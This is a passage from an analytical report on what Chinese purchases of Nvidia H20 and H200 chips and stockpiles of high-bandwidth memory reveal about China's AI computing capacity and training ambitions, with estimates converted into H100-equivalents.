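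The number of buyers can also mislead. Huawei rushed alone before 2020 because the ban was aimed at Huawei, so a single large buyer need not mean a single large project. Many importers may also be buying for only a few users. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites industry sources who said that SMIC, Huawei and others had acquired American equipment through shell companies and partner firms.

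Customs records do not show whether a machine was installed or stored, but a factory's output can help indicate which. The memory maker CXMT raised its capacity from 70,000 silicon wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a trade report cited by CSIS. It could not have done that with machines in storage. Huawei's growing stock of raw materials looks much more like a reserve.

The strongest evidence that buyers rush to purchase before controls is timing. The 2023 surges came after the controls were announced and before they took effect. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had named that memory as a logical next target. In July, a press report said that controls were likely, and within about two weeks there were reports of stockpiling of the memory itself. CSIS contrasts this speed with that of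 the United States and its allies, which had updated their controls only about once a year.

A company with an ambitious programme would watch for the same news, though. A deadline can explain why a company bought in August instead of the following March, but not why it wanted the goods. In the equipment case, deadlines explain the timing of the surge well. They are a weaker explanation for two years of high sales and the growth in capacity, which point to a lasting expansion that the controls made more urgent.

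### Why an innocent stock can still matter

Whatever a company's reason for buying chips, it or its government can later use them for something else. A rush to buy before a deadline should therefore raise an analyst's estimate of how large a training run a rival could carry out, even if it hardly changes how likely the analyst thinks it is that the rival plans a large run.

Stockpiled chips can remain useful for years. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei laptop and found a processor that TSMC had made in 2020, around the time the United States cut off the supply. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, more than a year after Washington banned sales of the H800s used to train it. DeepSeek disclosed that the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 2,000 H800s could provide in about two months. A country left with tens of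 thousands of spare chips after a buying rush could carry out many runs of that size.

The 100,000 A800s ordered for 2023 would have been enough for a training run about five times as large as the estimate for GPT-4's. Each does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they could perform slightly more than 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak. Four competing companies had ordered the chips, presumably for their own businesses, but a government could have forced the companies to pool them afterwards.

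Buyers can also change how they use equipment. ASML's finance chief said its machines were going to China for mature and "mid-critical" production, according to Gizmochina. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by CSIS, alleged that SMIC was buying tools ostensibly for older chips and using them for advanced ones. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors, so a tool bought for making older chips could add to the supply of those processors years later.

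An old stock of chips becomes less dangerous as the largest training runs grow. If they keep growing about fivefold a year, chips that could match the largest run when they were bought could, two years later, handle a run only one twenty-fifth the size of the largest. A stock is also only as useful as its scarcest part allows. Huawei, for example, had to write off materials it could no longer turn into products, and a buyer with a warehouse of accelerators but not enough servers, network equipment or power would be in a similar position.

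## What did China's H20 purchases after DeepSeek show?

When the October 2023 rules ended sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed the H20 for its Chinese customers. After DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, those customers ordered more H20s in the first three months of 2025 than they had probably received in all of 2024. The US government stopped the sales in April, and Nvidia then had to report its H20 sales and losses to shareholders, so outsiders can check the press reports against Nvidia's accounts.

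### A chip for running models

The H20 can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's speed, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The US rules limited arithmetic speed but not memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 very fast memory, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations. An H20 can read the model 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 produces tokens nearly 20% faster. Producing 57 tokens takes about 8 trillion operations, less than 3% of the 8-bit operations an H20 can do in a second.

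The comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it reads the model once for the whole group but does more arithmetic for each added user. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300, ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up. This may be why published figures for the H20's inference performance differ so much. IFP describes it as 20% faster than the H100, which fits a chip with few users, while Nikkei Asia gives it only 20% of the H100's capability, which is closer to a chip with many.

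H20 sales were already strong before DeepSeek's success. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* reported analyst Claus Aasholm's estimate that sales were growing 50% a quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. If both estimates are roughly right, Nvidia sold about 415,000 in the last quarter of 2024. At the same growth rate, it would have sold about 620,000 the next quarter, worth about $7.5 billion. An analyst should therefore have expected a record quarter even without DeepSeek.

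### From DeepSeek's release to the licence requirement

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, investors worried that cheaper AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost around $600 billion of its market value (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*). But DeepSeek let anyone download R1, so thousands of companies that could never have trained such a model could now run it. R1 also reasons at length before answering, which takes more inference than an ordinary chatbot's reply. Its 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, fit into the memory of a server with eight H20s but not that of a server with eight H100s.

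On 25 February Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their H20 orders since January. A source at a large Chinese server maker said smaller companies in healthcare and education were buying servers with H20s and DeepSeek's models, whereas before only rich financial and telecoms firms had bought AI servers. Reuters gave no order sizes. It noted that the threat of new US controls could be a factor, but its sources credited DeepSeek.

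Other outlets soon repeated the story with different emphasis. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Adoption Reportedly Fuels NVIDIA H20 Orders, Led by Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba* (2025) described the possible controls as a potential "key driver" of the orders, though still secondary to DeepSeek. Nolan attributed the boom mainly to DeepSeek and not to fear of regulation. All three articles rely on the same six anonymous sources, so an analyst should count the articles as one piece of evidence.

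In March, a notice attributed to the Chinese server maker H3C warned that its H20 stock was nearly gone and that international supply was uncertain. H3C then denied issuing it, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*.

The first public figure for the orders came on 2 April, when The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s from January to March, ahead of a possible ban. Nvidia's total sales in China were $17 billion in its entire previous financial year. Nikkei Asia later reported that the three companies had asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One of its sources valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion.

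The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Data Center Dynamics noted that, until shortly before Nvidia disclosed this, press reports had suggested that Washington had dropped the idea after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. According to a filing by NVIDIA (2025), the government said the requirement addressed the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory speed or link speed.

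Nvidia had no grace period to ship existing orders, as its finance chief, Colette Kress, complained on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Huawei's suppliers had 120 days to ship theirs in 2020.

### Orders, deliveries and blocked stock

The reported sums range from $2.5 billion to almost $18 billion because they measure different things. The table converts the main ones into H20s at $12,000 each, the price IFP used, and into H100-equivalents at 0.15 per H20. The sales figures come from NVIDIA's (2025) results, published on 28 May, for a quarter that began on 27 January, a week after R1's release.

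| What the figure measures | Value | H20s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from January to March, according to The Information | At least $16 billion | 1.33 million | 200,000 |
| Rush orders by three companies, according to Nikkei Asia | More than $12 billion | 1 million | 150,000 |
| Nvidia's sales from 27 January until the licence requirement | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | 57,000 |
| Sales Nvidia could not complete by 27 April | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | 31,000 |
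| Sales Nvidia expected to lose from then until late July | About $8 billion | 670,000 | 100,000 |

Nvidia's three figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in The Information's report. The match is partly luck, because some of the chips sold in February were probably ordered in 2024, and some of the $8 billion may have been sales that Nvidia expected but had no orders for yet. Still, the reported orders were evidently about the right size. Nikkei Asia's lower figure covers only three companies' rush orders. Its source also said Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth before the curbs, which agrees with the $4.6 billion.

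Nvidia had thus delivered less than a third of the value of the reported orders. Even without the licence requirement, it would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter, slightly less than the $7.5 billion that the earlier growth rate implied. The trend estimate is rough, but it suggests that the sudden change was in orders rather than deliveries. Nvidia has to commit to production months ahead, and it warns in its filings that lead times have exceeded a year and that customers may cancel or postpone orders. A buyer who knows this has reason to order early and in large quantities, whatever the chips are for.

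However, Nvidia had committed billions of dollars to a product for one country, which it would hardly have done unless it believed its customers were serious. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion it first expected because it could reuse some materials. Kress said the charge covered inventory and purchase commitments tied to orders received before 9 April. The charge was smaller than the $10.5 billion of lost sales because it reflected what Nvidia had paid or promised to pay for chips and parts, without the profit.

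NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025) puts its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, at $5.5 billion for the quarter, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. That total covers every product, including graphics cards for games, and counts each sale where the customer is billed. The H20 figure is a better guide to the supply of AI chips, though it does not show who bought the chips or where they installed them.

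Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban. Epoch AI assigns about 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware to the H20, then divides that revenue by a price of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip. The 13% comes from China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and the H20's known share in the spring of 2025. ChinaTalk's count of nearly 1.5 million H20s uses Epoch AI's data, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

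About three quarters of these chips, by value, had reached China before the post-DeepSeek quarter began, during a year that attracted much less attention.

### What the buyers probably wanted

Tencent's use of DeepSeek's model in WeChat, the messaging app used by most Chinese adults, is the clearest sign of a need for inference. Tencent began testing the feature in February. If 100 million people a day each asked five questions, and each answer, including its reasoning, ran to 2,000 tokens, the service would produce a trillion tokens a day. Nick Corvino assumed that one H100-equivalent serving business customers produces 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the service would keep about 52,000 H100s busy around the clock, and Tencent might need 100,000 to handle peak hours.

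If an H20 does as much of this work as an H100, three services of that size would need 300,000 H20s, somewhat fewer than Nvidia delivered. If it does only a fifth as much, they would need 1.5 million, more than all the orders. Given the right assumptions, inference could explain almost any quantity in the reports, so the size of the orders is weak evidence of whether the chips were for a training programme or for popular chatbots.

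Demand for inference alone doesn't easily explain why the companies wanted a year's supply by the end of May. Tencent was still testing its service, and no company could have been sure of needing so many chips so soon. The expected ban explains the hurry much better. Nikkei Asia's sources said the three companies had started preparing for a cut-off in 2024, before R1 existed. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told the newspaper that every major company had stockpiled H20s in advance because they were legal and worked well.

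A company with a secret training programme could have given the same explanation, so such remarks are only weak evidence. But they fit the timing, and another executive, whose firm supplied ByteDance and Alibaba, said its customers were calm after the ban because they had prepared for it. The customers had told the firm that their ambitious plans for new data centres had not changed. It is likely that DeepSeek's success raised the number of chips the companies expected to use and that fear of a ban led them to buy sooner.

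Who bought the chips counts somewhat against a concentrated effort. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent compete for users and cloud customers, and each had an obvious commercial use for the chips. A state programme would more likely have bought through one company or a few intermediaries, although Beijing could have let the rivals buy separately and pooled the chips later. Server makers also supplied hospitals and schools, which would have been an odd channel for such a programme because the chips would end up in small groups scattered across the country.

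A company that wanted to train a very large model might also have ordered H20s, even though they are inference chips and it would have needed many more of them than H100s. It would have preferred H100s, but the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could legally sell it. The H20 orders are therefore weaker evidence that buyers were focused on inference than they may seem.

H20s could also have helped training indirectly. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large models relied on H100s and H800s that companies had bought earlier, and that cloud providers were also using those chips to serve customers. A company could serve those customers with new H20s instead and return the stronger chips to training. Its largest possible training run would then grow, even though its purchases would look entirely commercial.

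### The case for alarm in March 2025

In March, a worried reader had reports of rising orders and the disputed H3C notice, but no figure for the total. DeepSeek had just shown that a Chinese developer could come close to the best American models, and three of China's richest technology companies were hurrying to buy the strongest chips they could get. None of them had commented on why. If they were preparing to train a much larger model, an outsider would expect to see purchases like these first.

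Training was also coming to depend on inference, which developers use in reinforcement learning and to write training data for later models. IFP made this argument in April, when it urged the government to stop the H20 shipments. A chip that generates text quickly can do much of that inference, even if it is slow at the earlier stage, when a model learns from a huge body of existing text.

Tencent may already have used H20s to train a large model, Hunyuan-Large. The software it published for the model mentions the chips, although the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of an existing model. US rules barred the chips from use in a "supercomputer", which for H20s meant a cluster of more than about 2,700 in a moderately sized space. IFP calculated that a cluster below that limit would have needed four to nine months, probably closer to nine, to do the model's 3.5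 × 10^24 operations, and concluded that Tencent had most likely built a larger cluster.

IFP may well have been right about that. To stay under the limit, the buyers would have had to split 1.3 million chips into nearly 500 separate clusters, which companies seldom do. But 2,700 H20s are equivalent to only about 400 H100s, and training Hunyuan-Large took less than a fifth of the operations estimated for GPT-4. A company can break the supercomputer rule in ordinary business, so even a proven breach would be weak evidence of a national effort to train the largest model.

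IFP's comparison of the orders with Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster owned by the American company xAI, needs a similar correction. The orders were for more than six times as many chips, but Colossus used H100s, as IFP acknowledges in a note. H100s are so much faster than H20s that the two had about equal total computing speed. In a single 100-day run at 40% of peak speed, all the H20s on order could have done about 6.8 × 10^26 operations, somewhat more than Grok 4's training took.

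Nvidia's results in May removed much of the basis for that fear, because they showed that only about 380,000 of the chips had been delivered since late January. Together, these could have done about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, ten times the estimate for GPT-4. That was still a lot of computing power in 2025, but the chips were split among several competing owners, who were using at least some of them to serve customers. There is no public evidence that anyone brought the chips together, but no one has published a full account of where they went, so it remains possible that someone did, particularly for reinforcement learning.

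### Washington reopens sales and Beijing discourages them

In July 2025 the US government changed course and said it would license H20 sales. President Trump defended the decision in August by calling the chip "obsolete", according to Brookings. The administration also planned to take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had received licences by late August, but the government had not yet published a rule on the 15% payment.

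The reopening could have tested whether the companies had merely bought early, because buyers with a lasting need should have returned quickly, especially after losing about $10 billion of expected deliveries. According to a second Fortune (2025) article, Kress thought Nvidia might sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitics allowed. This suggests some demand had survived, though Nvidia had an interest in stressing how much business it was losing.

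According to Brookings, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. From then on, the lack of purchases reflected government policy, so it is weak evidence of what the companies wanted.

NVIDIA (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China for the quarter that ended on 27 July, but the US government had blocked those sales for nearly the entire quarter, so the figure is not evidence of the Chinese government's attitude. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere that quarter, although Kress had said in May that the chip had no market outside China. Some of the stock meant for Chinese buyers therefore never went to China, even after the US government allowed sales again.

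Beijing's intervention is probably the best evidence against an urgent, state-led training effort at the time. At $12,000 a chip, Kress's $5 billion would have bought over 400,000 H20s in a single quarter, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. A government trying to assemble the largest possible cluster would have had strong reason to accept them.

Beijing could have turned the H20 away and still wanted a very large training run. Officials may have believed their own security warnings, or been willing to lose some computing power now to guarantee a market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Chinese companies also had alternatives. Nikkei Asia reported that they were looking for Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and speeding up tests of Huawei's chips, and smugglers were bringing in stronger chips than the H20.

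Sales had not recovered by spring 2026, when NVIDIA still left data-centre chip sales to China out of its revenue forecast. By then Washington had also opened a way for China to buy the H200, a chip that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) considered significantly better than China's own.

### Reading an order book

The most reliable figures came last. Reuters reported the surge on 25 February without giving a figure, The Information put a value on it on 2 April, and Nvidia disclosed its deliveries on 28 May, seven weeks after the licence requirement. A government that wanted to stop the chips before they left had to act earlier, relying on orders, which overstated the supply, and on guesses about what the chips were for.

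Total H20 orders don't directly measure buyers' ambition. They reflect how many chips buyers expect to need, how long they expect to wait for them, and how likely they think they are to lose access. In early 2025, all three factors increased orders.

The chips that did arrive still increased the maximum possible size of a Chinese training run. In less than three months, deliveries after DeepSeek's release added about 57,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 160,000 from earlier H20 sales, an increase of about a third.

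## What does a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory reveal?

H20s arrive in China with high-bandwidth memory attached, but Chinese companies that make their own accelerators have to obtain it separately. In 2024, nearly all of that separately obtained memory came from South Korea. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks. That would be enough for Huawei and other chipmakers to finish accelerators with about a million H100-equivalents of computing power, more than four times the combined power of all the H20s China imported.

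### Why memory sets the limit

A manufacturer builds an HBM stack by placing thin memory dies, each a single piece of silicon, on top of a base die that routes signals in and out of the stack. According to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, a newcomer faces different obstacles in making the memory dies, making the base die and bonding them together. A packaging company then mounts the finished stacks beside the processor and connects them with thousands of tiny wires. It can't add the stacks after packaging or substitute ordinary memory modules, so processors without HBM have to stay in storage until stacks are available.

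Loose memory stacks have few uses except in finishing processors. A company that only wants to train or run models buys or rents finished accelerators, so anyone who buys loose stacks in quantity almost certainly plans to finish processors or resell the memory to someone who will. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* puts the memory at about half the total cost of an H100, so few companies would hoard it without a use in mind.

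A large purchase of high-bandwidth memory is therefore strong evidence of planned domestic chip production. It is much weaker evidence of a concentrated training effort, because Huawei needs the same memory whether its chips go to one large cluster or to many small customers.

The type of memory can narrow down which chip the buyer plans to make. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, uses 16-gigabyte stacks of the HBM2E generation. The newer Ascend 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so Epoch AI assumes Huawei will put its leftover HBM2E into more 910Cs.

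### The rush of 2024

*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported, four months before the American ban, that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early 2024. The purchases helped bring China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue to about 30% in the first half of the year. That figure came from one anonymous source. Samsung's accounts would be better evidence, but the company declined to comment.

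The buyers also included Tencent and satellite makers. This mix is more consistent with a general fear of losing supply than with a single secret project, although Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the memory ended up with Huawei.

Micron had stopped selling HBM to China the year before, and SK Hynix had sold its whole output for 2024. Samsung had stock to spare and needed customers because it was still struggling to get its most advanced memory approved for Nvidia's chips. China's large share of Samsung's revenue partly reflects how little Samsung was selling elsewhere.

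BIS announced the ban on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung had probably produced most of those stacks before the announcement.

An analyst who followed only revenue shares could have mistaken the rush for a slowdown. Just after the announcement, Wang put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue for 2024 at 20%, well below the first-half figure, even though the biggest shipments were only just leaving. A share can fall because the seller's other business has grown.

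Wang's article cites a better sign of stockpiling, an estimate that Chinese AI chips accounted for just 1% of the world's HBM consumption in 2024. Even if Samsung had only a quarter of the world market, the estimated fifth of its HBM sales that went to China would be 5% of the world total. If the two estimates are comparable, China bought several times as much HBM as its chipmakers used.

### From stacks to finished chips

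The conversion from memory to accelerators is simple:

finished chips = stacks held ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for the 1.6 million chips that Patel and colleagues report. That figure doesn't account for packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%, meaning that 80% of chips work once the packaging company has joined processor and memory, which reduces the total to 1.3 million. Each 910C has about 76% of an H100's peak speed, so 1.3 million of them amount to about a million H100-equivalents.

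Huawei had used much of its share by the start of 2026. The table converts Epoch AI's calculation from gigabytes into stacks.

| Step | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| In 300,000 finished 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.2 |
| In 610,000 finished 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 4.9 |
| Lost in packaging | 1.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

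The amount in the last line is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after further packaging losses. That amount is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in them change it a lot. A packaging yield of 70% would leave enough for only about 150,000 chips, and a yield of 90% would leave enough for about 410,000.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They counted 507,000 Ascends for 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, mostly 910Cs. If all of those chips used memory from the stockpile, and Epoch AI is right about packaging losses and Huawei's share, only about 600,000 stacks would remain, enough for 60,000 910Cs. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory in chips Huawei made from late 2024 onwards. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about where the memory for the earlier chips came from.

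Analysts can use the same arithmetic to check production claims. ChinaTalk counted about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs made since early 2024. Allowing for packaging losses, those chips would have required 9.5 million stacks, just within Huawei's share. Blablová and Rahman cited 200,000 910Bs for 2024, a figure that Patel and colleagues consider far too low. An analyst who accepts it should also expect more leftover memory, because every 100,000 910Bs that Huawei did not make would have saved half a million stacks, enough for 50,000 910Cs later.

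### The processors from TSMC

Huawei also stockpiled processor dies. It obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC through an intermediary, in breach of the export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers, the silicon discs that hold the dies, cost only about $500 million. An order that small would hardly stand out in TSMC's accounts. Better evidence came later from a teardown of the 910C, which revealed TSMC dies alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

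The scarcer part limits the number of finished chips. A 910B has one die and four stacks, and a 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so each die needs four stacks. The 13 million stacks could serve 3.25 million dies, slightly more than TSMC had supplied, so with only these two stockpiles China would have run out of dies first.

SMIC's production made memory, instead of dies, the limit on Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. Together with the dies from TSMC, that was far more than Huawei had memory for. More dies would then add nothing to its output without more memory, and another million stacks would be enough for about 100,000 more 910Cs.

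Patel and colleagues also estimated how much the memory shortage would reduce Huawei's output in 2026. With enough HBM for every die that China's advanced factories could make, Huawei could finish more than 5 million 910Cs. Without further foreign memory, they expected it to finish about 300,000. An estimate based only on SMIC's factory capacity could therefore have overstated China's supply of AI chips more than fifteenfold.

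### What is left in 2026

Huawei did better than that forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, using memory from several sources. In the table's last column, each 950 counts as 0.5 H100s and each 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
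| 910C | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei avoided part of the HBM shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't use HBM. The 950PR reads its memory less than half as fast as the 950DT, and Huawei intends it mainly for the stage of inference when a model processes a user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. An analyst who tracked only HBM would miss half of Huawei's chips in 2026, though those chips are less suited to generating text.

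The estimate for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI attributes unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors to smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, a result it calls highly speculative. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a Shenzhen broker's statement that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 a gigabyte. The distributors presumably received much less than this street price, but if they charged even $30 a gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much memory.

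Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the old stockpile during 2026. No one has published an inventory, but memory seems very scarce. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers had sharply raised their prices. Stan cites a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory for their chips themselves, and that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. So the old stock may be nearly gone while new foreign memory keeps arriving.

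Chinese production has been slow to replace it. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that Chinese HBM was at an early stage and that technical problems were delaying mass production at CXMT. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. In October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that the company had sent samples to chip designers and would start limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the new memory performed more like the previous generation.

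These reports make Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Epoch AI had already made two cautious assumptions about timing, which together cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. It allowed five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, and it assumed CXMT would reach its forecast HBM capacity only at the end of each year. If none of those 240,000 chips appeared in 2026, Huawei's total would fall by about 14%.

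Epoch AI's full estimate is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. That comparison is a good guide to whether China can supply a whole industry, but a weaker guide to whether it could carry out one very large training run. At 15% of peak speed, the year's Ascends could together do about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, twice as many as Grok 4's training took. The half with HBM could do about 6 × 10^26.

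Huawei's software may be a bigger obstacle to such a run than the number of chips. A government could order Huawei to send a year's output to one building, but that would not fix the software. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

Memory will continue to limit Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, it will make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output. Running at 40% of peak performance, those chips could do 3.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. If the largest training runs of 2026 take about 10^27 operations and continue to grow fivefold a year, the largest in 2028 will take 2.5 × 10^28. Huawei's entire output for 2028 would then be too small to complete a run of that size in 100 days, although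 China could add chips from earlier years and foreign suppliers.

### How much warning, and about whom?

The memory purchases gave earlier warning of new chips than most other hardware signs do. Yang and colleagues reported the purchases in August 2024, and Huawei was still building chips with that memory in 2026.

However, the first reports gave no quantity, and Yang and colleagues' sources said the volume was hard to estimate. Patel and colleagues published the count of 13 million stacks in September 2025, eight months after the deadline, and by then Huawei had used much of the memory. In August 2024 an outsider could conclude that China meant to make more of its own accelerators, but could not tell whether it would make 100,000 or a million.

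Analysts will learn less from foreign purchases as Chinese production grows, because memory that CXMT makes in Hefei and Huawei uses in Shenzhen never crosses a border and so doesn't appear in customs records. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei also plans to disclose its own HBM design, with twice the data-connection density of the Samsung and SK Hynix chips now in mass production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

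An analyst would then have to look further back, to purchases of equipment for making HBM. CXMT reportedly began buying such equipment in February 2024, and more than two and a half years later it was only starting limited production of HBM3E. Such purchases can give years of warning, but they don't clearly indicate HBM production, because many of the same machines also make ordinary computer memory.

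Even a perfect count of stacks would not show who receives the finished chips, but evidence about a particular customer can. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Taiwanese news report, says that DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for $2.56 billion for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The chips would amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 15% to 40% of peak performance.

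The report is thinly sourced and describes an order rather than a delivery. DeepSeek also has a popular model to serve, so it might want the chips for inference. But if the report is accurate, it is far better evidence of concentration in one company than the roughly 800,000 stacks of memory the order would require, because that memory could equally have gone into chips for hundreds of customers.

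Huawei has asked customers to bring their own memory, which could make the two kinds of evidence overlap. A stack that a developer buys for its own Ascends is evidence about that developer, while a stack in Huawei's warehouse could end up with any customer. But much of this trade now goes through unofficial channels, so outsiders are more likely to learn of it from brokers and leaked orders than from trade statistics.

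## What do the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong say about Beijing's priorities?

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese chipmakers were running short of memory while a large supply of finished American accelerators sat in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from 6 November, put the supply at about 600,000 H200s. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing had not approved large imports.

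An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong had nearly three times the computing power of all the H20s China had imported, enough in principle for a training run four times the size of Grok 4's. It was hard to tell what Beijing wanted from the H20 trade because Washington had interrupted it, but Washington had approved the H200 sales and Beijing was holding them up.

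### How the chips got stuck

President Trump cleared the H200 for approved Chinese customers in December 2025, in return for 25% of the sales. By May 2026, according to Reuters, Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" of the chips had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

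The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, officials wanted the companies to turn to Chinese processors first.

Sizable deliveries began in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was deciding on each purchase separately. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* describes the approvals as a concession to pressure from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. If that is right, ByteDance was pushing for the chips against the state's resistance,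 the opposite of what one would expect in a state-led effort. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had about 10,000 each by November.

Chinese regulators reportedly wanted companies to keep most of their US quota of H200s in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. Mainland companies could still use the chips over a network, but 600,000 of them would draw about 750 megawatts before cooling, at the rate of the Amazon cluster described earlier, and Hong Kong cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware. Unless that changes, the chips are idle and add nothing to China's computing power.

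### Official statements and anonymous reports

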